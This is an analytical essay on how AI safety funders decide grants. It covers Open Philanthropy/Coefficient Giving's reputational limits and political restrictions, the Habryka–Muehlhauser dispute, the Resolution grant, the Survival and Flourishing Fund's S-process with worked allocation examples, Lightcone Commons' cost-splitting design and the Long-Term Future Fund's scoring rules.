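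Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, told Moskovitz that the new policy looked like a blacklist of a whole community. Moskovitz largely conceded that it was broad. He said he had first tried to be more selective, but could not predict from a proposal which grants he would later regret. He also said that AI safety deserved more of his limited attention, and he did not complain that the groups were too worried about AI.

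Berger said the decision meant that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant likely to take up Good Ventures' limited attention. In effect, before recommending a grant, staff had to consider both how much money it required and how much trouble it might cause the donors. This would explain how donors can have strong preferences and still approve nearly everything that reaches them.

### The charge that reputation decides

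Later in 2024, Habryka made a much broader accusation. Lightcone had lost funding, so he had an interest in the matter, and he described his argument as partly speculation about people with reasons to hide their motives. But he was confident about the general pattern. He believed Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. He also believed its grantees in long-term risk had to be people who would not embarrass it, say weird things or annoy its allies. He thought staff would never state these conditions, since doing so would itself be embarrassing, and that groups that didn't work them out would get less money.

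Habryka named many groups and people that he thought were shut out. The groups included MIRI, Lightcone, the Long-Term Future Fund, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality and several education programmes. The people included Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Joe Carlsmith. He was less sure about Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and the writer Scott Alexander.

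He then qualified the list. By "unable to get funding" he meant that the people on it couldn't get funding for the work they considered most important. He accepted that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, could very likely get money, and that Christiano's organisation had mostly avoided it because of conflicts of interest. He also thought Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on the list in 2022, directly or indirectly. Carlsmith is an odd inclusion, because he worked for Open Philanthropy at the time. Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving names Carlsmith among its longest-serving staff who left in 2025.

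Even if the list is mostly right, it is weak evidence that alarm about AI counts against a grantee. Yudkowsky expects catastrophe, but Hanson has argued for years against Yudkowsky's version of the danger, and some of the education programmes don't campaign about AI. Most of those listed have ties to the rationalist community or are willing to say strange things in public, which fits Moskovitz's own explanation fairly well.

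Habryka thought that a grantee could safely criticise OpenAI, and could criticise Anthropic if it mixed the criticism with praise. He thought it would be slightly risky to tell Anthropic that it was harming the world and should stop. He considered this a smaller problem than the others, and thought that Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about it.

Another commenter, who disagreed with Habryka about a good deal, more directly accused Open Philanthropy of trying to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers, including the risk of losing control of AI. Staff would presumably have answered that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The commenter agreed that inexperience was a real problem, because few people understood both the technical arguments and government, but thought Open Philanthropy had repeatedly chosen caution when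 it should have backed the people willing to be explicit.

If true, this would mean that staff penalized people for expressing alarm, at least when the speaker was young and the audience was powerful. But the commenter named no project, official or date, so outsiders can't check whether staff objected to what was said or to who was saying it. The commenter also thought the blocking had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm.

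### Muehlhauser's reply

Near the end of 2024, Muehlhauser responded to what he called misconceptions about his team's grants. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines most of what it sees, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. Staff often thought a project was good but a poor fit for their team or for Good Ventures. They could then suggest it to more than 20 other donors. In the previous year, his colleagues working on catastrophic risks had helped move tens of millions of dollars from such donors, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had just stopped funding.

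This help has limits, as Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors turn down most of the suggestions they receive. Staff presumably check the donors' interest before formally approving a grant, since a 99.5% approval rate would otherwise be hard to explain. He also described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible AI funders that his organisation advised. If so, a group too controversial for Good Ventures may find most of the alternatives stricter.

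Habryka replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. The growth figures in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter suggest that other donors provided very roughly 15% of the total in 2024. Habryka was counting only money that those donors would not have given anyway, so the share of about 5% that he implied for them could also be correct. By either estimate, a group that Good Ventures would not fund was competing for a small part of the budget.

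Muehlhauser was more persuasive about criticism of AI companies. He wrote that these companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that his grantees criticised them too rarely. He added that some grantees promoted rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. He later posted a list of critical statements by staff and grantees. It wrongly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected this when Habryka asked about it. The list still supports his main point, since a grantmaker who privately punished criticism of AI companies would be unlikely to publish a list of it.

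### The dispute over right-of-centre grants

Muehlhauser partly confirmed Habryka's charge about politics. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this restriction had fuzzy boundaries and was far narrower than Habryka claimed. For example, Good Ventures paid for the Horizon fellows, who bring AI expertise into government and regularly deal with Republicans. But working with Republicans does not make a group conservative, so this example does not fully answer Habryka.

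People have struggled to find clearer examples. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone suggested Civita, a Norwegian think tank that had worked with conservative legislators on foreign aid. Habryka pointed out that his complaint was about American politics, which a Norwegian think tank has little bearing on.

Muehlhauser also argued that money was not the main obstacle. His team had searched for right-of-centre projects for years and found only a few that met its standards. Other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available for such work. He invited anyone with a good idea to apply. He also noted that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre.

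Habryka did not believe that good projects were so scarce, and thought that Open Philanthropy did not know the right people. The two explanations are compatible. If conservatives hear that the largest funder will not support them, fewer will start AI safety groups, and the grantmaker will then truthfully report a shortage of proposals. Nobody can measure this effect from a list of grants, because the missing groups were never started. Muehlhauser's promise of money from other donors should have weakened the effect, but only among people who heard the promise and trusted it.

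The restriction has since loosened. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and would also support research on digital minds. It added that the change might not matter much in practice, since it was already working with more donors. Coefficient Giving's AI governance funding call, which closed in January 2026, welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum. These statements are good evidence that a political limit existed in 2024, but weaker evidence that it has gone, because they don't show that the newly eligible work has received grants.

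### Resolution and the case against a penalty on alarm

Coefficient Giving's grantmaking since 2024 suggests that it is not averse to alarm about AI. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Berger's letter for the organization. He also admitted that people who expected powerful AI soon had made better predictions than he had. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for years she had not fully felt the urgency of her colleagues working on AI, but that it had become very real to her. By September 2026, the front page of Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious safety projects, began, "The world is not ready for transformative AI."

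The grant to Resolution is a more specific test. Resolution is a nonprofit, founded in June 2026 under the name Sequent, that tries to find stronger reasons for confidence in an AI system before anyone trains a superintelligent one. Its researchers combine mathematical theory with experiments and use AI to speed up both. Its founders wrote in their launch post that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that it was unclear whether alignment would be ready by then. They also thought AI companies' experimental programmes were unlikely to provide such confidence in advance.

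Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* was blunter. It described companies building a "dangerous object" very fast, said that superintelligence might come in the next few years, and commented, "This is bad!" The grant is $108 million outright, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution can give a small part of the money to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is initially its only funder, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

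Six weeks is very fast when complex grants usually take four to six months, and Berger called this one "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The staff evidently did not see short timelines or doubts about the companies' plans as signs of bad judgment, and may well have seen them as reasons to hurry.

However, the grant to Resolution is not a fair test of everything Habryka alleged. Geoffrey Irving, who publicly leads its work, had been a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. His group does technical research, and it called the outlook unclear in its launch post, whereas Yudkowsky would have predicted disaster. Few people alarmed about AI would pose less reputational risk than someone with Irving's career. The grant shows that Coefficient Giving will pay alarmed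 people a great deal of money, but not that it would do the same for someone whose public writing could embarrass it.

The evidence for a penalty on controversy is much stronger, because a lot of it comes from the donor himself. Moskovitz said that he weighed grants by the trouble they caused him, and that he had drawn the limits broadly. Staff then set a higher standard for projects likely to cause such trouble. This probably costs some alarmed groups money, since people who publicly predict human extinction also tend to attract critics. A calm group with embarrassing associates would have the same problem. Moskovitz has since put money into Lightcone Commons, so his attitude towards at least part of the rationalist community may have softened. But in his March letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger warned that working with more donors would tempt the organisation to become more cautious,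 and called this temptation "somewhat appropriate".

Halt advocacy is harder to judge. Soon after the grant, Irving told the podcast host Tom Reed that governments should slow the race to superintelligence now, and that ideally they would have done so already. His group depended on a single funder at the time, and up to $52 million of its grant was still conditional, so he presumably did not expect to be punished for saying this. But Coefficient Giving is paying Resolution for research, not for Irving's opinion about slowing down.

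A group that exists to campaign for a halt would face several obstacles that Irving did not. Its work would fall outside the six areas in the last governance call. Its investigator would have to believe that the chance of a backlash was small, and Moskovitz has said that he does not share the wish for a pause. The group could be turned down on any of these grounds even if everyone involved agreed with it about the danger. There is no public record of Coefficient Giving's reasons for rejecting a halt campaign, so a penalty on this kind of work is likely but unproven. If such a penalty exists, the donors' and staff's doubts about a halt explain it better than any dislike of alarm.

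## How SFF and Lightcone Commons divide money among evaluators

At Coefficient Giving, a grant usually needs an investigator who wants it and at least one colleague who agrees. At SFF, a project can get a large grant because one recommender is enthusiastic about it, even if most of the others would have given it nothing. For a group that divides opinion, such as one campaigning to halt AI development, this difference could matter more than whether Tallinn or Moskovitz is more worried about AI.

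### From application to grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process". An applicant first asks for a speculation grant, which is an advance on any grant the round later awards. SFF gives budgets for these advances to people it calls speculators. In the 2025 round, applicants who received an advance were guaranteed consideration by every recommender, according to SFF's announcement of the results. By 2026, recommenders could also let in applicants without an advance. Habryka learned of this change in the comments on his launch post for Lightcone Commons, but said he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling anyone that the advance was optional in any meaningful way.

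If the final recommendation is larger than the advance, SFF pays the difference. If it is smaller, the applicant keeps the advance. For example, speculators awarded the Center for AI Safety $433,911, and it kept the full amount even though the recommenders later settled on $289,000. Overpayments like this added $0.59 million to the 2025 round.

Each recommender then draws a marginal value function for every project they want to fund. This is a curve showing how much they value the next dollar to the project, given what it already has. The curve normally slopes downwards, since most groups have a better use for their first $100,000 than for their tenth. The software calculates grant sizes from these curves, so recommenders don't have to propose them.

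Tallinn draws curves too, but his are for recommenders. He states how much he values letting each recommender direct the first dollar, the millionth dollar and so on, and this determines how much money each one controls. The software then simulates the spending, sending each recommender's money to whichever project they value most after counting what the others have already given it.

The recommenders can see the simulated grants while they can still debate them. In an earlier round, which distributed $21.29 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had them choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person backs as many topics as they like. They revised their curves until the end of the last meeting. Tallinn can also revise his curves, adjust the final amounts, and make grants that the process did not endorse. His view of AI risk can therefore affect the results at several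 points, but he doesn't need an opinion about each applicant.

### A halt campaign under two rules

Suppose evaluators A and B each have $100,000 to give to two projects, a halt campaign and research on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do. A values the first dollar to the campaign at 10 and the first dollar to the research at 4. B values the first dollar to the research at 10. Each of these values falls in a straight line to zero when the project has $200,000, so A values another dollar to the campaign at 5 once it has $100,000.

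If each evaluator spends a separate budget, each project gets $100,000. B puts everything into the research. A puts everything into the campaign, because even the last dollar there is worth 5 to A, while a dollar of research is never worth more than 4 to A. The split is the same whether B thinks the campaign is useless or disastrous.

Suppose the software averages the two evaluators' curves and uses the result to spend the $200,000. If B values the campaign at zero, the first dollar to the campaign has an average value of 5, and the first dollar to the research has an average value of 7. The software gives each dollar to the project where it is worth more, until the next dollar is worth the same to both. If the campaign gets *x* thousand dollars and the research gets the rest, this happens when 5(1 − *x*/200) = 7*x*/200. *x* is then about 83, so the campaign gets about $83,000 and the research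 about $117,000.

If B thinks the campaign is harmful and values every dollar to it at minus 10, the average value of the first dollar is zero and each later dollar is worth less, so the campaign gets nothing. Between these two cases, each extra point of harm that B sees reduces the campaign's funding by about $8,300.

Separate budgets therefore protect a contested project in a way that averaging does not. Averaging values is harsher on such a project than averaging proposed grants, which is what the imaginary committee in the previous section did. The sceptic on that committee could propose a grant of zero for MIRI, but not a negative grant to cancel the one a colleague proposed.

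The donor can still remove this protection. Suppose the donor values the first dollar directed by A at 10 and the first dollar directed by B at 5, with both values again falling to zero at $200,000. A then controls about $133,000 and B about $67,000, and the campaign gets $133,000. If the donor swaps these values, the campaign gets $67,000. A donor who agreed with B that the campaign was harmful could give A no money.

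Separate budgets also protect bad projects. Suppose a campaign would do harm, and each of twelve evaluators has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one wants to fund it. Discussion should catch some of these mistakes, but an evaluator who remains convinced can still fund it. Muehlhauser, who worries about policy grants whose effects could be good or bad, would presumably see this as a serious flaw, while someone who thinks the field is too cautious would probably see it as the system's best feature.

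### The 2025 round by track

SFF used both rules in 2025. Twelve people were recommenders, six on the Main Track and three each on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. SFF also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the equally weighted average of everyone else's. Its curves determined where $3.58 million went, about a tenth of the $34.33 million round.

Main Track recommenders directed $14.97 million, Freedom Track recommenders $13.99 million and Fairness Track recommenders $1.8 million. SFF had expected the specialised Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct between $2 million and $4 million each. The average was about $4.7 million per Freedom recommender, $2.5 million per Main recommender and $0.6 million per Fairness recommender. Tallinn's curves and final adjustments determine how much each recommender controls, so he is mostly responsible for these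 differences. They are probably a better guide to his preferences than any single grant in the round.

The track names do not reliably show what the money funded. Applicants who flagged their work as relevant to freedom received $11.82 million from all recommenders combined, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom recommenders' money must have gone to applicants who did not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so much that the divisions had become less meaningful.

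The table gives ten of the recommendations, in thousands of dollars, with small differences due to rounding.

| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
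| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| Ovelle Bio | 559 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 667 |

MIRI's row looks much like the campaign in the invented example. It had the third-largest recommendation of the round, with 97% coming from the Freedom Track and nothing from the average of all the recommenders. That source is a little odd for a group seeking a worldwide ban on superintelligence, since the track's three recommenders were assigned to think about freedom. One of them was Mowshowitz, whose pessimism is close to MIRI's, but SFF did not publish each person's recommendations, so the money may have come from either of the other two.

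MIRI's zero from the average is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly two-thirds of the projects on SFF's list got nothing from the average, including SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA and is not known for being alarmist. The average had a budget of only $3.58 million, and the simulation accounts for what other recommenders have already given. MIRI might have received money from the average if the Freedom recommenders had not supported it, or if the average had been used to allocate the whole $34 million. A zero also does not mean that anyone thought MIRI was harmful, since a project can fall below the cut-off when everyone likes it a little.

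Other rows suggest that being alarmed about AI did not make a group controversial among these recommenders. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had the largest recommendation of all and drew on both big tracks and the average. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, also drew on all three. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, depended on the Freedom Track even more heavily than MIRI did. If MIRI divided the recommenders, the reason is more likely to be its particular plans or its need for more money than its pessimism.

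Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, is a better test than MIRI of whether separate budgets protect contested work. SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a recommendation, and at least two did so for Ovelle, while nobody did for MIRI. Ovelle still got $667,000, of which $559,000 came from the Main Track and $108,000 from the average. Even in the average, objections from two people out of twelve did not cancel the others' support, though in the invented example the objector was half the panel.

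### Recommenders who lead an applicant

MIRI's leaders, Soares and Bourgon, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. SFF's announcement doesn't include a rule for recommenders whose employer has applied. Soares and Bourgon may have stayed out of the discussion of MIRI, or SFF may have ignored their curves for MIRI, but the published results don't show whether either happened.

The Main Track gave MIRI $46,000, about 0.3% of the money it directed, which is at least reassuring. If Soares and Bourgon controlled average shares of the track's budget, they had about $5 million between them, so they could have given their own institute far more. But SFF does not restrict what recommenders tell each other outside the process, so they could have influenced colleagues on the Freedom Track. The table doesn't show whether they did.

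MIRI also had an indirect interest in a second grant. The $593,000 recommendation for the Eisenstat Research Program listed MIRI as the charity that would receive half the money on the programme's behalf. The Main Track contributed $251,000 of the $593,000. Such overlap is hard to avoid when recommenders come from a small field. Lightcone, which helped develop the S-process software, was recommended for $1.31 million in the same round.

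### How matching pledges change the ranking

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add to what a group raises from other donors, up to a limit. The applicant chooses a deadline and a rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. MIRI chose a one-to-one rate for a pledge of $1,392,000, so it had to raise the same amount elsewhere by the end of 2025 to collect the full pledge. MIRI's entire recommendation consisted of this pledge and a $215,000 speculation grant it had already received.

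The pledges listed in the announcement total $8.83 million. To claim it all, groups would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. Four groups that chose the lowest rate account for more than half of that, $9.1 million. FAR.AI, a technical safety organisation, had to raise nearly $2.9 million to collect its $719,000, and GovAI, a policy research centre, had to raise about $2.8 million to collect $696,000.

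A group might accept such poor terms because SFF rewarded applicants for taking pledges. Its software increased a project's value to account for the outside money the project would have to attract. At the lowest rate, each of Tallinn's dollars came with four from someone else, which could make even a moderately useful project look like a good use of his money.

This makes it harder to interpret the results for FAR.AI and GovAI, which got the most money from the average. FAR.AI got 74% of its total that way and GovAI 57%, which could mean that most recommenders thought reasonably well of them. But both had chosen the lowest matching rate, so the software's adjustment may have helped. The adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because Lightcone got only $40,000 from the average and the Effective Institutions Project got nothing, even though both also chose the lowest rate. The Tarbell Center,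 which supports journalism about AI, got $402,000 from the average with an ordinary one-to-one pledge.

SFF wants pledges to attract new donors and make its grantees less dependent on one source. But the pledges also make Tallinn's money harder to collect for a group that nobody else will fund. A halt campaign might win over one recommender and then lose most of the grant because it cannot find a second donor. A more moderate group with several willing donors would not have this problem, even if the recommender liked it less. Some of the outside money would also have arrived without a pledge, as a former SFF applicant pointed out in a comment on the launch of Lightcone Commons. In those cases, the software rewards the applicant for money that the pledge did not attract.

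### Complaints about the 2026 round

The weaknesses of the process became more obvious in 2026, when recommenders had about 200 proposals to evaluate instead of about 120. In the forum post *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender named Zach complained that SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work but required much more. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Zach thought he had not read any application in full, because they were too long, and said that recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

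SFC, the organisation that runs SFF, replied that recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. Apart from the extra skimming, the required workload was the same as the year before. SFC also disagreed with Zach's view that recommenders had no good way to divide the work, because the software let them claim proposals for closer investigation. When Zach complained that the software had deleted his notes, SFC checked its records, found that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost some text, and offered to restore them.

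SFC did not really answer the more serious complaint that recommenders' curves often failed to represent their opinions. Zach described an experienced recommender whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Zach objected, the recommender changed some of the curves. Another participant in the round replied that they might be that recommender and that the figure had made more sense in context, but otherwise endorsed the post. Zach also suspected that several recommenders had left the matching-pledge settings at their defaults, having learned how the pledges worked only at the very end.

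Mistakes like these matter more with separate budgets, because a contested project may depend on one person's curve. In the invented example, suppose A thinks the campaign could use $200,000 but accidentally draws a curve that reaches zero at $50,000. The software gives the campaign only about $45,000 and sends A's other $55,000 to the research. B has no reason to notice the mistake, because B never wanted to fund the campaign.

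Zach also thought that recommenders knew too little about how long applicants' existing money would last and whether Good Ventures would fund them anyway. He pointed out that Good Ventures is often happy to fund such groups itself and let more flexible donors support good projects that it won't. If SFF's recommenders overlook this, some of Tallinn's money may replace Moskovitz's, leaving less for projects that only SFF would consider.

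Applicants also had reason to complain, because the form was very long and five months passed between the deadline and the decisions. SFC answered that speculation grants were meant to get money out faster, and that speculators had approved more than $8 million of them in April and May. It also feared that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. One commenter, used to American medical research grant applications that could run to over 100 pages, found SFF's form easy in comparison.

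The most important complaint for halt advocacy was about eligibility. Zach wrote that SFF had recently tried confusing policies meant to limit how many advocacy projects it funded. SFC corrected several of his other statements but not this one. Zach did not explain why SFF wanted this limit, and legal limits on political activity by charities could matter as much as doubts about campaigning. Whatever the reason, separate budgets don't help a project that recommenders are not allowed to consider, even if one of them would have supported it.

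Despite all this, Zach thought the grants themselves were moderately good. He guessed SFF produced more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget, and he thought it did well at keeping power with the donors rather than a foundation's staff. He hoped SFF's donors would move to the system Habryka was about to launch if it turned out to be better.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

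Habryka opened that system, Lightcone Commons, to applications in the summer of 2026. In this version of the S-process, each evaluator submits a funding order, a ranking of projects that also indicates how much each should get before the next one becomes a better use of money. Donors can rank projects the same way, rank evaluators they trust, or do both.

When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. Suppose Tallinn is giving $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and both want a project to get $100,000. Tallinn pays about $67,000 and Moskovitz $33,000. If Tallinn wants it to get $150,000, he pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $117,000.

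If Moskovitz wants to give the project nothing, Tallinn pays the whole $150,000. The project loses nothing, but Tallinn has $33,000 less for whatever comes last on his list. A donor's disapproval therefore usually takes money from a different project. If Tallinn and Moskovitz disagreed about most projects, Tallinn would run out of money sooner, and some of the controversial groups near the bottom of his list would miss out.

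No donor or evaluator can block a grant that another donor wants to make. In his launch post for Lightcone Commons, Habryka wrote that he wanted people who strongly disagreed to be able to share costs where they did agree. He had earlier accused Open Philanthropy of avoiding grantees who might embarrass it. *The commons without the tragedy*, the platform's home page, similarly criticizes funders who police their grantees' reputations for the sake of publicity. Habryka reserves the right to refuse to send a grant through Lightcone's own charity or company, but donors can pay grantees directly.

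A donor who strongly objects to someone else's grant can still leave, because a round ends only when each donor has approved their own final allocation. Habryka's tentative list for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, provided other donors gave another $10 million. He expected about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and about $300,000 from two smaller donors.

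On those figures, the other donors would have supplied about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, they would have supplied about $9.3 million, just under what Tallinn required. Moskovitz could not veto a grant, but by leaving he might have put twice his own contribution at risk. There is no sign that he threatened to leave, and Tallinn might have waived the condition. Still, a platform that depends on a few large donors has some reason to avoid upsetting them, even if they cannot veto grants.

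Habryka has more influence over the evaluators. He chooses them himself, except for any that donors bring. His first list included himself, Mowshowitz, Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Caleb Parikh, who runs the LTFF. At least three of the seven think that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic if someone built it soon. Habryka also hoped to recruit people with other outlooks, such as Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind. Lightcone's staff give each application star ratings before evaluators see it, and one commenter asked whether this would steer money towards projects the staff prefer.

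Lightcone Commons dropped several features of SFF's process, some of which Zach had complained about. Applicants do not need a speculation grant, evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and the software gives matching pledges no special credit. Lightcone Commons also has no tracks for particular subjects, although donors can promote subjects they care about. For example, people can use its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* option to apply to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and their applications also go into the ordinary round.

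Donors normally pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. If donors followed evaluators' recommendations for an entire $20 million round, the evaluators would share $400,000. According to the discussion *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used the S-process, paid five evaluators $20,000 each. A percentage gives evaluators a reason to work harder, but also to recommend what rich donors already like.

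### The first round

By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had settled its first round of grants and published a report on them. The fullest account from an evaluator is *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a post from 10 November whose author directed about $5 million and earned $100,000. The author had not expected to control so much, and heard that it was probably because their list looked so different from the others. If so, donors valued disagreement among evaluators. An evaluator who repeats everyone else's choices adds little, since those projects will get money anyway.

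This evaluator was not especially keen on campaigning. They favoured policies that would make it possible to slow AI down, but not ones that pushed automatically for an immediate pause. Of the money they directed, 53% went to policy work, 26% to what they called epistemics (projects that help people form accurate beliefs) and 17% to advocacy. Only 4% went to work on AI safety itself, partly because they suspected that some of it subsidised AI companies. They passed over several advocacy groups that other evaluators had supported, fearing the groups would make things worse, but later wondered whether this had been too cautious.

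The author also disclosed that 30 to 40% of the money went to people they were close to or had another clear conflict of interest with. One $150,000 recommendation was for a forecasting organisation where the author worked part-time. The author told the donors about these conflicts and did not recommend themselves or their own company. Donors can use such disclosures to discount a recommendation, but only if they have time to read them. Habryka suggests that donors who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours on a round.

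The $5 million was enough to fund $11.2 million worth of projects on the author's list. Most of the difference presumably came from other people who wanted the same projects and shared the cost. The author also mentioned that donors had vetoed some items. Habryka had promised that no donor could block another's grant, so this probably means that donors refused to let their own money go to particular projects on a list they otherwise followed. Other donors would then still be free to pay for those projects, and a donor could trust an evaluator's judgment in general while avoiding recommendations that would embarrass them.

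Nobody outside the platform can tell which projects these were. Some recipients, mainly policy groups, asked to stay private, and the author said Lightcone's headline totals had wrongly left out the hidden grants. The projects the author discusses by name account for about $5 million of the $11.2 million list. The rest includes lobbying organisations the author considered very good value but would not identify.

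## Small grants, regrantors and individual donors

People with an unusual idea and no organisation behind them seldom applied first to Coefficient Giving or SFF. The LTFF was the obvious place for them to apply from 2017 until it closed in 2026. Its managers shared one budget and averaged their scores, so a contested project lacked the protection that separate budgets give in the S-process. Regrantors and private individuals can fund a project without anyone else's agreement, and some of the largest gifts to groups openly alarmed about AI have come from individual donors.

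### How the LTFF scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) originally ran three funding rounds a year and later accepted applications at any time. Many applicants wanted a few months' pay. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes fictional but representative grants, including $7,500 for a physics student moving into AI safety and $120,000 for a year of research on how language models work internally. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and reached 2.9 in the summer of 2023, when money was short.

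Suppose an investigator gives a halt campaign +5 and two colleagues give it +1 each. The average is 2.33, which would have been enough for funding in early 2022 but not a year later. The fund would have treated the campaign the same as a project that all three managers thought fairly good.

A manager who strongly opposed a grant could move the result much further than one who strongly favored it. With a threshold of 2.5, a score of +5 is 2.5 points above the threshold and a score of −5 is 7.5 points below it, so it takes three scores of +5 to offset one of −5. A fourth +5 would raise the average to 3.0, and the grant would pass.

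In practice, a manager hostile to an application often never saw it. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund until 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that by default only one manager looked at most applications, with her as a second reader. For these applicants, the choice of manager probably mattered more than the averaging rule.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the managers also leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. The managers thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible big success than everyone's mild approval. This preference conflicts somewhat with the averaging rule, since one +5 and two zeros average only 1.67. Neutral managers presumably gave scores close to the threshold, or none at all.

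One disputed grant was $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The investigator strongly supported it, but two managers who had studied it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. Some managers worried that the group was spreading itself too thin and that poor work would give newcomers a bad first impression of the field. Habryka, then also a manager, had heard of many people the group had helped. The managers approved the grant in a vote. *What kinds of grants tend to be most controversial among fund managers?* describes similar disagreements, in which one manager believes a research project could save the world and another thinks it is useless.

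The Long-Term Future Fund said it tried to be very willing to fund "weird things" that its managers favoured on their inside views. Muehlhauser gives a lot of weight to the opinions of people who disagree with him. An applicant with a strange plan therefore had a better chance with the fund than with Muehlhauser, even if its managers were no more worried about AI than he was.

The managers also differed from Muehlhauser on what makes a grant harmful. His example was regulation that backfires. The ARM Fund, a sister fund started by the same team, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it is particularly concerned about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. These concerns count more against researchers who work closely with AI companies than against people who want to stop those companies.

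The fund's best-known grantee for warning the public was Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining the dangers of AI. The LTFF was his first significant funder, when, according to the ARM Fund, others were sceptical of explaining the subject outside academic papers and dense blog posts. It later gave him $121,575 for another year. His videos typically get between 100,000 and 200,000 views, and the managers considered his outreach more successful than that of almost anyone else explaining technical AI safety. The grant shows that they would pay for public warnings, though Miles explains the arguments patiently and was not asking for money to organise protests.

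### Dependence on Open Philanthropy, and the fund's closure

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3m |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1m |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4m |

The first two rows come from Bergal and the third, which counts grants actually paid, from Zhang and colleagues. The average grant stayed between $35,000 and $38,000, but the acceptance rate fell. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported in *April 2023* (2023) that managers accepted 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Managers accepted only 19% in the following eleven months. In total, the LTFF gave just under $35 million in more than 820 grants, according to EA Funds, its parent organisation. SFF gave about as much in its 2025 round alone.

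Open Philanthropy had historically supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money and had employed Bergal since 2021, while she was chairing the fund. When the two organisations began to separate in August 2023, EA Funds reported that some LTFF managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than its own grantmaker thought necessary. A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, recalled that the team had also relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of applicants. So a large donor can influence a small fund's choices without asking for anything, because the fund's managers try to guess what the donor would think.

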